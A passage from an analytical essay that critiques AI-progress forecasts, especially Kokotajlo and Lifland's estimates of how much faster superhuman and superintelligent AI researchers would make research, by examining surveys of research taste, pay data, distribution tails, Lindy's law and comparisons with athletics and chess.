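The eight respondents weren't a random sample either. They were friends of two forecasters who expected AI research to accelerate sharply, and they may have shared some of the forecasters' views about how much talent matters. Larger and broader samples are feasible. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews in August and September 2025 with 25 leading researchers from companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, and from several universities.

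Kokotajlo and Lifland also asked about whole companies, but the later steps of their forecast depend on the ratio between individuals, which could be higher or lower. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026), an essay from a research institute that studies trends in AI, describes a model in which researchers search independently for ideas. Each additional researcher of the same quality adds less, because the others have already found much of what that person would find. A company full of top researchers would then gain less than the ratio between individuals suggests, so the individual ratio would be higher than 6.25. But excellent colleagues might make each other better, which would make the individual ratio lower.

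The exact wording of the question also matters because Kokotajlo and Lifland paraphrase it in two ways. In one version everyone is *as good as* the best researcher, and in the other the company has only *copies* of the best researcher. They think it could be a serious drawback that a thousand copies would share the same blind spots, and they apply a separate discount for this when they estimate what an AI laboratory could do. If some respondents had already allowed for it, the forecast would discount for it twice.

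There is also no objective check on the answers, and none of the respondents has seen a company staffed entirely by its best researcher's equals. In its May 2026 survey on AI use, METR (2026) warned that people asked about the value of their work often seem to think about speed instead, and that gains in speed usually overstate gains in value. Respondents could make a similar mistake when estimating their colleagues' ability, but here it might lead them to underestimate it, because a researcher with excellent taste may work no faster than anyone else and still choose far more valuable experiments.

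### What pay can tell us

Kokotajlo and Lifland also point to pay as evidence that researchers differ greatly. In the summer of 2025, Meta was recruiting from its rivals for a new superintelligence team. Fortune (2025) reported offers to top researchers of up to $300 million over four years, and The Decoder (2025), citing *Wired*, reported that at least ten such offers went to OpenAI employees. The *New York Times* reported that one recruit, Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old who had left his university course, agreed to $250 million over four years (cited in Axios, *These AI experts are getting offered boatloads of cash by Zuckerberg*, 2025).

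Some of the claims about pay were probably exaggerated. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said Meta was offering his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Gerut (2025) reported in *Former OpenAI researcher Lucas Beyer pours cold water on $100 million Meta signing bonus* that one of Meta's recruits denied this. According to *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*, Meta's chief technology officer told employees that $100 million was the total pay offered to some new hires, and that the company was paying a premium for a small number of leadership roles. A leader's pay also reflects the ability to manage and recruit people, so it is a poor measure of research skill.

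Even with these caveats, pay differs widely. Deitke's reported package averages over $60 million a year. Epoch AI roughly estimates that most researchers at leading companies earn around $1 million a year, and average postdocs around $50,000. If pay were proportional to research ability, Deitke would be about 60 times as good as a typical colleague, which is roughly ten times the ratio from the survey of eight.

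But there is good reason to think pay isn't proportional to ability. The economist Sherwin Rosen argued in 1981 that small differences in talent can lead to very large differences in income when one person's work can reach a large market and buyers can't make up for lower quality by buying more. A popular singer can reach millions of listeners at once, and two mediocre concerts don't replace one good one. A plumber can fix only one sink at a time, so even an exceptional plumber earns a fairly ordinary income.

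Both conditions seem to hold in AI research. A better training method can improve a model that hundreds of millions of people use. Suppose a company earns $20 billion a year from its models and one researcher's judgement increases that by half a percent. The company could pay that researcher $100 million a year and break even. This calculation does not depend on how much better the researcher is than their colleagues.

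Limited computing power makes it hard to replace a superstar researcher with several very good ones. In an example from Epoch AI, a company can run only ten large experiments at a time. A very good researcher gets useful insights from two of them, and a superstar from three. Hiring more very good researchers doesn't help much, because they tend to get the same two insights. The superstar is only 1.5 times as good by this measure, but the company has no other way to get the third insight.

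Pay is also much more unequal in occupations where work can reach a large audience. In US data that Epoch AI cites, actors at the 90th percentile of pay earn 4.2 times as much as the median actor, while the ratio for truck drivers is 1.4. This fits Rosen's argument but doesn't prove it, because acting ability might vary more than driving ability.

High pay has other possible causes. Researchers who move to a competitor know the results of expensive experiments that their new employer hasn't run. Companies that believe they are in a race for an enormous prize may pay a lot for a slightly better chance of winning it. Companies may also overestimate how much individual researchers matter.

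Kokotajlo and Lifland also cite salaries as a reason to doubt the lower half of the lognormal curve. The lowest-paid researcher's salary is much closer to the median than the highest-paid researcher's is. Hiring standards may be part of the reason, but Rosen's argument implies the same pattern in pay even if ability is symmetrical around the median on a logarithmic scale.

So the offers are good evidence that companies think the best researchers are hard to replace, but weak evidence about how much better those researchers are. Companies could offer packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars whether the true ratio is 2 or 20.

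### What a more capable researcher is worth

Forecasters also need to convert differences between people into differences between AI systems. One way is to estimate how much faster research would go if the AI systems doing it were trained with ten times the effective compute. Tom Davidson, whose 2023 report modelled how quickly AI might transform the economy, has given two different answers.

His own model's central assumptions imply that a tenfold increase in effective compute speeds up research by 4 times. He then made a calculation based on human researchers, combining the ratio between top and median researchers from the survey of eight with an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research of how much effective compute would raise an AI from the level of a weaker human expert to that of a stronger one. This gave a speedup of only 2.2 times for each tenfold increase. He had originally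 got 1.5 because he used the figure for a real company, 2.5, instead of the figure for a company of median researchers, 6.25.

The published figures imply that Greenblatt's step was roughly a 200-fold increase in effective compute. If each tenfold increase makes research 2.2 times as fast, the whole step makes it about 6 times as fast, which matches the survey. Under Davidson's original assumption of 4 times per tenfold increase, the step makes research about 24 times as fast. That assumption therefore holds only if the best researchers are much further ahead of the median than the survey's respondents thought, or if an AI needs much less than 200 times the compute to cross the same gap.

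Davidson suggested that part of the discrepancy arises because, in Greenblatt's estimate, some of the extra compute goes into running more copies of the AI and making them think faster. If all of the extra compute went into making the AI more capable, the human-based figure would be higher than 2.2. Davidson acknowledged that this part of his model is very uncertain.

He said 2.2 might also be too low because the world's most capable researcher can find ideas that are easy for them and almost impossible for everyone else, so nobody has taken them yet. The gain from the tenth-best researcher to the best might then be as large as the gain from the median to the best in the survey. Kokotajlo and Lifland didn't ask their eight friends about the tenth-best researcher. The twelve-person survey comes closer, since it covers the 90th percentile, and its answers show no sign that each standard deviation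 is worth more towards the top.

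## Extending the human spread beyond the best researcher

Nobody has observed research taste better than the best human's, so forecasters extrapolate from the differences among human researchers. They take the gap between the median and the best researcher, add more gaps of the same size above the best, and assume that each one speeds up research as much as the first. Kokotajlo and Lifland did this in April 2025 with a few multiplications, while the AI Futures Project's December 2025 model uses a curve.

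### How the 2025 forecast reaches 250

Kokotajlo and Lifland start from a laboratory of superhuman AI researchers, which they estimate works 25 times as fast as an ordinary human one, thanks to its speed, its copies and its uniformly excellent staff. The superintelligent AI researcher has the same speed and the same number of copies, so only its skill is higher. The calculation has three steps:

1. Take the survey's ratio for taste alone between a company of top researchers and a company of median ones, which is 3.25.
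2. Square the ratio, because the definition places the superintelligent AI researcher two such gaps above the best human on a logarithmic scale. This gives a lead of 10.6, which Kokotajlo and Lifland round to 10.
3. Multiply the 25 by 10 to get 250.

The full ratio of 3.25 is right for this step because every copy in the AI laboratory starts at the level of the best human and improves. A real company would gain less from making everyone as good as its best researcher, because it already employs some excellent people.

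The third step also assumes that better taste speeds up the whole laboratory in proportion. Kokotajlo and Lifland argue that if an AI chooses experiments that are *N* times as valuable, progress goes *N* times as fast, however long the experiments take to code and run.

### From 250 to 2,000

The figure of 2,000 is for artificial superintelligence, an AI vastly better than the best humans at every cognitive task. For this figure, Kokotajlo and Lifland compare the best human with the median of a whole profession, a wider gap than the one inside a leading company. They measure the distance in steps. One step is the move from the superhuman to the superintelligent AI researcher, and it counts as a factor of 10.

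They guess that the median machine-learning professional is slightly better than the worst researcher at a leading company. If that worst researcher is as far below the company's median as the best is above it (one "company gap"), the best human is a little under two company gaps above the field's median. Superintelligence is twice that far above the best human, or a little under four company gaps. The superintelligent AI researcher is already two company gaps above the best human, so slightly less than one step remains.

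They add about half a step for becoming equally good at everything else, on the grounds that much of an AI's research skill would carry over to other fields. The total is 1.25 steps. Ten to the power of 1.25 is about 18, which would take the multiplier from 250 to about 4,400. Kokotajlo and Lifland reduce the 18 to 8 and arrive at 2,000. (Their text applies the 8 to the superhuman AI researcher, but that would give only 200. The sum works only from 250.)

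They make the reduction because they expect *r* to fall. In their model, *r* is the number of times the value of an AI's labour doubles each time the total research effort spent on improving it doubles. A lower *r* delays superintelligence, but it shouldn't change how fast a superintelligence does research once it exists. The reduction makes more sense as a general discount for extrapolating so far beyond the evidence.

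The estimate of how long humans alone would need to cross the same distance uses 1.5 steps instead of 1.25. Both adjustments make the forecast slower, but they aren't consistent, because a factor of 8 is only about 0.9 of a step. Using 1.5 steps in both places would give a multiplier of about 7,900.

### What other ratios would give

The table repeats the calculation with other ratios. The 25 stays fixed, and the last move counts as 0.9 of a step, as it does in the published figure of 2,000.

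| Median-to-best ratio | Lead over the best human | Superintelligent AI researcher | Artificial superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 100 | 350 |
| 3.25 (published) | 10 | 250 | 2,000 |
| 6.25 | 39 | 980 | 26,000 |

Doubling the ratio multiplies the third column by 4 and the last by about 14. The ratio comes from eight people's impressions of their colleagues, so it wouldn't be surprising if it were off by a factor of two.

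Both alternatives, 6.25 and 2, are plausible. The first is the survey's figure for research ability as a whole, and it would be the right one if engineering skill continued to matter. The second is roughly what Kokotajlo and Lifland would have used without the survey. Before seeing the answers, they guessed 4 for research ability as a whole, and dividing that by the survey's factor of 1.9 for engineering gives about 2 for taste.

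A narrower human spread would also lower the starting point of 25, which includes a factor of 2.5 for bringing all staff up to the level of the best. If the overall ratio were 4, that factor would be 2, the starting point would fall to 20, and the superintelligent AI researcher would have a multiplier of about 80.

The forecast's simulation includes none of this uncertainty, because Kokotajlo and Lifland use a single value for each multiplier. They list this among its limitations.

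### The value of labour and the speed of research

The definition and the survey also measure different things. Kokotajlo and Lifland define the superintelligent AI researcher by its skill at the relevant cognitive tasks ("basically value of labor"), leaving out the limits that scarce computing power puts on results. Survey respondents estimated how much faster research would go, so their answers should already reflect any such limits.

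The mismatch doesn't change the answer if progress always depends on labour in the same way. Suppose progress rises as the square root of the value of labour. A ratio of 3.25 in progress then means a ratio of 10.6 in labour. Two gaps of that size multiply the value of labour by 112, which multiplies progress by the square root of 112, or 10.6, as before.

But chips may become a tighter constraint above the human range. If progress there rises only as the fourth root of labour, the same 112-fold increase in labour speeds up research by just 3.25 times, and the multiplier is 81 instead of 250. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that working in terms of labour directly would give roughly the same result. That is plausible if taste raises the value of every experiment, because the gain then doesn't depend on running more of them.

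### Counting in standard deviations

The AI Futures Project's later model replaces the two jumps with a continuous scale. It assumes that a researcher *z* standard deviations above the median has e^(0.42*z*) times the median researcher's taste, so each standard deviation multiplies taste by about 1.5. The model applies the same formula past the best human.

| Standard deviations above the median | Share of people above this level | Taste relative to the median | Taste relative to someone at 3 |
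|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 740 | 3.6 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 in 1 billion | 13 | 3.6 |
| 9 | 1 in 9 billion billion | 45 | 13 |

The 3.7 figure is for the one-in-a-thousand researcher, who is 3.09 standard deviations above the median. The superintelligent AI researcher is about 9 standard deviations above the median, so its lead over the best human is close to the tenfold lead in the 2025 forecast.

The two definitions agree only if taste is lognormal. The 2025 version doubles a gap in the logarithm of skill. The December version specifies the share of researchers from imaginary parallel Earths whom the AI would beat. That share determines how rare a researcher as good as the AI would be, but the lognormal curve is needed to work out how good that is.

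In the new model, AI systems gain a fixed number of standard deviations each time effective compute grows tenfold. Each standard deviation multiplies taste by a fixed factor, so taste rises as a power of effective compute, with an exponent of 0.248 in the model's median case. A tenfold increase in effective compute therefore multiplies taste by 1.8, a gain of about 1.35 standard deviations.

The same exponent affects whether research keeps accelerating. AIs with better taste find better algorithms, which raise effective compute, which improves taste again. But further improvements get harder to find, which the model represents with an exponent of 0.315. If training compute stays fixed and only taste improves, each doubling of research speed takes about 1.2 times as long as the last (2^(0.315/0.248 − 1)).

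If the exponent for taste were the larger one, each doubling would take less time than the last. The AI Futures Project calls this a taste-only singularity, and it happens in 38 percent of the model's simulations. In the 2025 forecast, each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the one before, and 17 percent of the new simulations are at least that fast. The project attributes most of the difference to a lower estimate of how quickly AI systems improve at taste. It based that estimate on how fast they have moved through the human range on other measures.

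The human spread still strongly affects the result. If a one-in-a-thousand researcher had more than about 5.3 times the median's taste, and AI systems gained standard deviations at the same rate, the median case would reach a taste-only singularity. That threshold lies between the 3.7 used in the model and the 6.25 for overall research ability.

The group has since revised its forecasts, mostly for other reasons. Kokotajlo (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, moved his median date for the full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid 2028. He gives four reasons, none of which involves taste. Three concern how quickly AI systems are improving at long coding tasks, and the fourth is a lower estimate of how long those tasks must be before coding counts as fully automated. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two more ways of predicting when AI will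 automate coding, one based on the speedup engineers already get from AI and one based on revenue.

The estimates of the human spread rose slightly during 2026, to between 4 and 4.35. At those ratios, the superintelligent AI researcher would have 16 to 19 times the best human's taste, compared with 14 times at a ratio of 3.7. This difference is small relative to the uncertainty about whether the formula holds beyond the best human.

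### Whether the pattern continues

The extrapolation places humans and AI systems on a single scale of taste. But AI systems tend to have uneven abilities, and Ryan Greenblatt expects that to continue. In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, he writes that an AI that competes with top experts in a profession might already be radically superhuman at parts of the job.

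Excelling at only one component of taste would help an AI less than excelling at taste overall, because the components probably multiply. Suppose taste consists of three independent abilities, such as finding a good problem, recognising a worthwhile result and knowing when to stop. An AI nine standard deviations above the median at one of them and average at the others would have 9 times the median's taste, compared with 45 times if it were nine standard deviations above the median in taste overall. An AI's taste may also become outdated. Researchers learn taste largely from watching experiments succeed and fail, and an AI that rapidly advances its field could reach problems where its earlier experience no longer applies.

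The model also assumes that every standard deviation is worth the same factor. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, questioned this after discussing the model with Lifland and his colleagues. He had no idea whether someone nine standard deviations above the median would really find research ideas 50 times as good. (His 50 is 3.7 cubed, with the best human rounded to three standard deviations.)

Lifland replied that the model has a built-in limit on taste, so each additional standard deviation adds less as an AI approaches that limit, though an exponential is a good approximation around the human range. As evidence from within that range, he cited the survey of twelve, which gave ratios of 1.01 and 0.95. A ratio of 1 would mean that each standard deviation is worth the same throughout the range. He advised treating this evidence with great caution.

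Those figures come from within the human range and tell us very little about nine standard deviations. The next table uses a simple S-shaped curve to show why. It is an illustration with invented limits, and the AI Futures Project's own curve may have a different shape. If *M* is the highest possible taste relative to the median, taste at *z* standard deviations is

*M* / (1 + (*M* − 1)e^(−*kz*)),

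with *k* chosen so that the one-in-a-thousand researcher always has 3.7 times the median's taste. The last column gives the result that the survey should have found.

| Highest possible taste | At 6 standard deviations | At 9 standard deviations | Survey ratio to expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 13 | 45 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 times the median | 13 | 44 | 1.00 |
| 100 times the median | 12 | 33 | 0.99 |
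| 20 times the median | 9.5 | 16 | 0.97 |

With a limit of 20, the superintelligent AI researcher would have about 4 times the best human's taste instead of 12 times. But the expected survey result under that limit is 0.97, which lies between the two figures the survey produced. The difference would be hard to detect even with a far larger survey, because respondents would have to judge their colleagues to within a few percent.

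The curve could just as well bend upwards. The distribution could be lognormal up to the one-in-a-thousand researcher and then follow a power law that starts at the same steepness. Nothing would look different inside the company, but the one-in-nine-billion-billion researcher would have about 375 times the median researcher's taste.

Kokotajlo and Lifland may have been imagining something closer to a power law. They speculate that if there were a thousand Earths, or a million, someone on one of them would have perhaps 10 times the taste of today's best researchers. That doesn't fit their lognormal distribution. If today's best is one in a thousand and has 3.25 times the median's taste, a million times as many people would produce someone with only about 3 times the taste of today's best. Finding someone with 10 times the taste would take about 30 million billion times as many people. Under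 a power law through the same two points, it would take about 190,000 times as many.

The curve might also break at the human maximum, because differences in ability beyond that point would have other causes. Researchers differ because of their genes, education and experience, but they all have human brains. AI systems improve through more computing power and better algorithms, which might not continue the human curve at the same rate.

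Redwood Research argues that, naively, returns to ability in AI research shouldn't stop immediately above the human range, because they are large near the top of it. But six standard deviations above the best human is further than the best is above the median, and Greenblatt considers it plausible that returns fall off sharply just beyond the human range, without any sign of this within it. Tom Davidson's point about ideas that only the most capable researcher can find suggests that returns could instead rise.

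### How many standard deviations AI systems gain

A forecast also depends on how quickly AI systems climb this scale. Greenblatt estimates that they gain 1.2 standard deviations for every tenfold increase in effective compute, with very wide error bars. He assumes that the same increase also allows 3 times as many copies and 1.25 times the speed. Putting all the effort into skill would give slightly more, perhaps 1.3 or 1.4 by his later estimate. This is very close to the 1.35 implied by the AI Futures Project's model, though both estimates are based partly on how AI systems have moved through the human range on tests.

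His evidence comes from four comparisons:

| Comparison | Standard deviations per tenfold increase |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on exams | about 1 |
| OpenAI's o1-preview, o1 and o3 on programming and mathematics contests | about 1 |
| AlphaGo Zero learning the board game Go | 2 to 4 |
| Human brain size and IQ | 2 to 6 |

For the exams, he converted each model's percentile among human test-takers into standard deviations. GPT-4 scored 0.5 standard deviations above GPT-3.5 on the SAT, a test for American university applicants, and 1.9 above it on a calculus exam. The five results he gives average 1.2, for an increase in effective compute that he estimates at 10 to 30 times.

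People whose brains are one standard deviation larger, or about 12 percent, score about 0.3 standard deviations higher on IQ tests. A brain ten times as large is about twenty such increases, which suggests a gain of 6 standard deviations. AI companies increase the amount of data along with the size of the model, so a brain ten times as large may correspond to a hundred times the training compute. In that case, the gain is 3 standard deviations for each tenfold increase in compute. Greenblatt gives this brain comparison little weight, but it raises his estimate above 1.

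None of the four comparisons measures research taste. The exams and contests have questions with known answers, and a game of Go has a clear winner. Choosing experiments has neither, which could make taste harder to train, so AI systems might improve at it more slowly than at exams, contests and Go.

If the estimate is right, the gains would be large. Greenblatt's median guess is that in the first year after AI systems fully automate research at a company, better software raises effective compute a millionfold. Six tenfold increases add 7.2 standard deviations. He expects these systems to start about half a standard deviation below the best human AI researcher, so they would finish 6.7 above. The superintelligent AI researcher is about 6.2 above, so he expects roughly that milestone within a year. (His standard deviations describe a field of 2 million people and the AI Futures Project's describe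 one company, but he also puts about three of them between a company's median researcher and its few best.)

If each standard deviation multiplies taste by 1.5, the six tenfold increases multiply it by about 21. If AI systems gained 2 standard deviations per tenfold increase, as in the lower estimates for Go and for brains, taste would be multiplied by about 160. If they gained 4, it would be multiplied by about 26,000, and the model's built-in limit would affect the result more than any human measurement.

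Greenblatt also considered a scale based on rank, in which a tenfold increase in effective compute improves an AI's rank among human professionals by a factor of 20, so the 2,000th best in a field becomes the 100th best. Above the best human, the ranking continues over many imaginary Earths. Six tenfold increases would take an AI from the 10th best researcher in a field of 2 million to the best on about 6 million Earths. On a bell curve, that is only about 2.5 standard deviations above the best human, which means less than 3 times the taste at the same factor of 1.5 per standard deviation.

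He prefers to measure ability above the human range in standard deviations because he thinks rank would understate how far AI systems can pull ahead. He thinks the best Go program anyone could build today would easily beat the best player from a billion Earths, and perhaps from any number of them. But we can't infer from Go wins how much more value a researcher that far ahead would get from an experiment.

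The Go example also raises a problem for the AI Futures Project's definition. Greenblatt guesses that physical limits on the brain cap human ability at around seven to nine standard deviations above the median. The superintelligent AI researcher is at about nine. If no possible human is that good, the AI beats every human on every imaginary Earth, and its percentile no longer measures how far ahead it is.

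His other method avoids converting compute into standard deviations. Forecasters could wait until AI systems match the best researchers, and then measure how long the systems took to get there from the median employee's level. If that took two years, and the next year brought as much progress as five years at the earlier rate, the AI systems would move 2.5 median-to-best gaps beyond the best human. If each gap multiplies taste by 3.7, they would have 26 times the best human's taste.

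AI would probably already be speeding up research while the systems crossed the human range, so forecasters would have to correct for that speedup. If the crossing took one calendar year at three times the normal pace, it would represent three years of ordinary progress. Five more years of ordinary progress would then cover only 1.7 gaps, reaching about 9 times the best human's taste.

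## Where the ceiling might lie and whether AI could reach it

Research taste probably has an upper limit, because anyone can learn only so much from one experiment. But Kokotajlo and Lifland expect an AI at the limits of intelligence to be at least 1,000 times better than the best humans at choosing experiments. In the *AI 2027* scenario, the progress multiplier reaches 1,000,000 by 2035.

They treat the second figure as tentative and put little effort into it, since their story would be much the same if the multiplier levelled off at 1,000, though their best guess is that it would go much higher. The second figure also includes more than gains in taste. In their forecast, a laboratory of AIs with the best human's taste has a multiplier of 25, so a thousandfold improvement in taste would raise it to 25,000. The remaining factor of 40 must come from other sources, such as discoveries that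 unaided humans would never make.

In METR's simpler timelines model, research output rises by a factor of 300 to 3,000 by 2035 if computing power and algorithms keep improving at current rates. Research output isn't quite the same as the multiplier, but the scenario's figure is still more than 300 times the top of that range.

### The argument for a high ceiling

Kokotajlo and Lifland start from how research taste varies among people. The best researcher at a leading company has about three times the taste of the median one there, who is already well ahead of the median AI researcher worldwide, and most people couldn't do the work at all. They see a long upper tail in this distribution, with no sign that it is nearing a limit.

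Kokotajlo and Lifland use Lindy's law to guess how much further the tail could go. This rule of thumb says that things tend to last about as long again as they already have, so a pyramid that has stood for millennia will probably stand for millennia more. By analogy, the unseen part of a distribution should be about as large as the part already seen. The best possible human would then be about as far above today's geniuses as those geniuses are above their more ordinary peers. Kokotajlo and Lifland call this highly speculative. They claim only that the top of the distribution is probably not the best person measured so far.

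If human ability doesn't peak with today's best researchers, a larger population should contain better ones. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that a thousand or a million Earths would yield a tenfold improvement. Human minds are also a tiny part of the range of possible minds. AI developers can change a system's size, learning algorithm and architecture, or combine several designs, and Kokotajlo and Lifland think designs much more efficient than the brain probably exist. They don't know how much this would add, and compare themselves to a caveman who wades into the sea and wonders how deep it gets miles from shore.

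*On the Possibility of a Tastularity*, a short argument posted in an online discussion, suggests that small differences between brains can have large effects on research taste. The very best researchers have almost the same brain size, genes and experience as researchers at the 90th percentile, yet their taste may be ten times as good. If such small differences matter that much, minds that differ from the best human brains by up to a thousandfold in size, experience and other respects should include some with far more than 10 times the taste.

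This argument is reasonable if differences between brains explain the tenfold gap. If luck, funding and a good supervisor explain much of it, the gap is weak evidence of what changing a brain would do.

### What Lindy's law assumes

Lindy's law has a proper justification when it is applied to durations. The 2026 Astral Codex Ten blog post *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* illustrates it with geysers. If a geyser last erupted 100,000 years ago, it almost certainly won't erupt in the next hour, because you would have had to arrive at the very end of a very long cycle. If it last erupted ten minutes ago, an eruption within the hour is quite likely.

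The calculation assumes only that you arrive at a random moment in the cycle. The fraction of the cycle that has passed is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, so the chance that the whole cycle is more than *x* times as long as the time so far is 1/*x*, which is 50 percent for twice as long and 10 percent for 10 times as long. This is a power law with a constant of 1. Astral Codex Ten applies it to the trend of rapid AI progress, which has lasted about seven years, and gets a 22 percent chance that the trend ends within another two (1 − 7/9). The post also expresses uncertainty about what such a distribution means for AI.

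The best researcher's level of research taste depends on evolution, education and how many people go into research. None of these is equivalent to the random arrival, so there is no reason to expect that level to be a random point between zero and the maximum.

Even if the rule did apply, the ceiling it gives would depend on whether the gap is measured as a difference or a ratio. In the survey of eight, the best researchers had 3.25 times the median's taste, a difference of 2.25. Adding that difference again puts the ceiling at 5.5 times the median, only 1.7 times the best. Multiplying by the same ratio again puts it at 3.25 times the best. A ceiling of 10 times the best requires starting from the median AI researcher worldwide. The best researcher is perhaps 10 to 33 times above that median, so applying the ratio again puts the ceiling 10 to 33 times above the best.

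The claim of a thousandfold lead is even more sensitive to this choice. If distance is measured in ratios, a ceiling 1,000 times above the best researcher is 6.9 times as far from the company's median as that researcher is, so Lindy's law gives a 15 percent chance that the ceiling is at least that high. Starting from the worldwide median instead raises the chance to between 25 and 34 percent. If distance is measured in differences, the chance is below 0.1 percent. Every version puts the chance below 50 percent, so the case for a ceiling that high has to rest mostly on the argument about other possible minds.

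### How far people exceed a threshold

Lindy's law also implies a particular kind of tail. To see this, take everyone above some threshold *u* and calculate how far above it they are on average. Statisticians call this the mean excess. For the curves in question it is:

- *u*/(*a* − 1) for a power law with constant *a* (if *a* is above 1), so it grows in proportion to the threshold
- roughly *s*²*u*/ln *u* for a lognormal with a median of 1, so it grows more slowly than the threshold
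- the same at every threshold for an exponential distribution, in which each extra unit cuts the share of people above by the same factor.

Under Lindy's law stated for averages, the average excess equals the threshold. This holds only if the distribution is a power law with a constant of 2. The table compares three tails that have the same average excess above a threshold of 3.7 times the median, which is the level of the one-in-a-thousand researcher in the AI Futures Project's later model.

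| Threshold, relative to the median | Exponential | Lognormal (*s* = 0.42) | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 13 | 0.49 | 0.91 | 1.7 |
| 45 | 0.49 | 2.2 | 6.0 |

In that model, people above the one-in-a-thousand level exceed it by 13 percent on average. For people above 45 times the median, which is about the level of the superintelligent AI researcher, the average excess is 5 percent. Under Lindy's law, the average excess would be 100 percent in both cases. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 2025 forecast also assumes that ability is lognormal, so their argument for a high ceiling relies on a different distribution from the one in their calculations.

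### A thousand Earths

The size of the population matters in the same way. The best of 1,000 people is typically about 3.09 standard deviations above the median, and the best of a million is about 4.75 above it. If each standard deviation adds 0.42 to the natural logarithm of taste, the difference of 1.66 adds 0.70, so the best of a million is about twice as good as the best of 1,000. If taste instead follows a power law with constant *a*, the best person in a population 1,000 times larger is 1,000^(1/*a*) times as good.

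The next table starts from 1,000 researchers and shows how much better the best one would be if there were a thousand or a million times as many.

| Distribution | A thousand Earths | A million Earths |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential tail from the previous table | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| Lognormal, 0.42 (taste at AI companies) | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| Lognormal, 0.75 (papers by Brazilian fellows) | 3.5 | 8.9 |
| Power law, constant 3 | 10 | 100 |
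| Power law, constant 1.84 (papers by AI authors) | 43 | 1,800 |

The constant of 1.84 corresponds to the fitted exponent of 2.84, which is a poor guide to the top of the field. The guess of 10 is about right for a million Earths if taste varies as much as the fellows' paper counts do, or for a thousand Earths if the tail is a power law with a constant of 3. It is much too high if taste has the narrow spread that the AI Futures Project uses, because then only about one person in 10^17 is 10 times as good as the one-in-a-thousand researcher.

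*On the Possibility of a Tastularity* gives a more cautious version of the argument, in which a tenfold improvement on the best researchers takes a population trillions of times bigger. That would be nearly enough even under the narrow spread, since a trillion times as many researchers would include one 7.8 times as good as the current best. But the same argument assumes that the best researchers are about 10 times as good as those at the 90th percentile, which implies a far wider spread. If the best are one in a thousand and the distribution is lognormal, a population about 2,000 times bigger would be enough.

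### Looking for a limit in athletics

When a distribution has a ceiling, the mean excess shrinks as the threshold approaches it. This gives statisticians a way to estimate limits that nobody has reached. Suppose that sprinters who run faster than 36 km/h exceed that speed by 0.4 km/h on average, and that those who run faster than 37 km/h exceed it by 0.3. If the excess keeps falling along a straight line, it reaches zero at 40 km/h, which is the estimated limit. (These speeds are invented.)

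*Records in Athletics Through Extreme-Value Theory* (Einmahl and Magnus, 2008) applied this kind of method to the personal bests of top athletes. It estimated limits of 9.29 seconds for the men's 100 metres and 2:04:06 for the men's marathon. Haile Gebrselassie beat the estimated marathon limit in September 2008 with a time of 2:03:59, and Kelvin Kiptum ran 2:00:35 in 2023. For the 100 metres, Einmahl and Smeets published a new estimate of 9.51 seconds in 2011, after Usain Bolt had run 9.58.

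Einmahl and Magnus meant their limits to apply under the training, equipment and rules of the time, so later marathon times don't necessarily show that their method failed. But even though they had precise times for hundreds of athletes, a small change in conditions was enough for a runner to beat a supposed limit. People forecasting research taste have much weaker data, just a couple of small surveys of people's impressions.

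Predicting where AI progress itself will level off has been no easier. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's measurements of the length of task that AI systems can complete, and concluded that the fastest growth was already over. Astral Codex Ten lists this among plateaus that forecasters called too early, because the next model released didn't fit the curve. The list also includes energy forecasters' repeated predictions that growth in solar power would level off. An S-curve is almost identical to an exponential in its early stages, so small changes in the data can greatly change the estimated ceiling.

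A limit on human runners isn't a limit on machines. Bolt's top speed was about 45 km/h, and the air speed record is about 3,500 km/h. Astral Codex Ten describes that record as a series of plateaus, in which propellers and then turbojets reached their limits and a better kind of engine took over. The spread of human performance doesn't show how well machines could do. Sprinters are tightly bunched near their limit, yet aircraft go far faster. Film revenues have a long tail, but that is no reason to think a machine could make a film that earns a thousand times the record.

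### Chess engines and the best players

Chess is a closer comparison, since it is a mental skill and has a good scale. On the Elo scale, a given rating gap always implies the same expected score. Magnus Carlsen's peak rating, in 2014, was 2882, about 380 points above the 2500 that a grandmaster needs. The best chess programs are rated around 3600 on hobbyists' lists, about 700 points above Carlsen's peak. Those ratings come mostly from games between programs, so they match the human scale only roughly. At a gap of 700 points, Carlsen would be expected to score fewer than two points in a hundred games.

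The programs are therefore almost twice as far above Carlsen as he was above an ordinary grandmaster. Kokotajlo and Lifland define the superintelligent AI researcher by the same kind of lead over the best human, so AI has already achieved a comparable lead in at least one field, chess. Reaching that lead took more than twenty years after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and computers became much faster in the meantime.

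Kokotajlo and Lifland add that Carlsen could study chess for billions of years and never play as well as the top programs. If research is similar, AI systems could eventually reach levels of skill that humans can't.

But chess also has a ceiling. Two perfect players would probably draw every game, so a nearly perfect player gains little from further improvement. In noughts and crosses, any attentive adult already plays perfectly, so no machine can do better.

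### Errors that no skill can remove

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that there are relatively few real-world tasks at which AI could surpass humans by as much as it has in chess. They think humans are already close to the limit at many other tasks because of irreducible error, which no amount of skill can remove. For example, they expect that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained humans at forecasting elections.

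It isn't clear how close AI research is to this situation. Suppose one in ten of the best researcher's experiments leads to an improvement, and all improvements are equally valuable. Someone with perfect foresight would run only the experiments that work, and would find 10 times as many improvements with the same number of experiments. If chance prevented anyone from picking successful experiments more than half the time, the limit would be 5 times as many. For a thousandfold advantage, each improvement would also have to be 100 to 200 times as valuable as the ones the best researcher finds.

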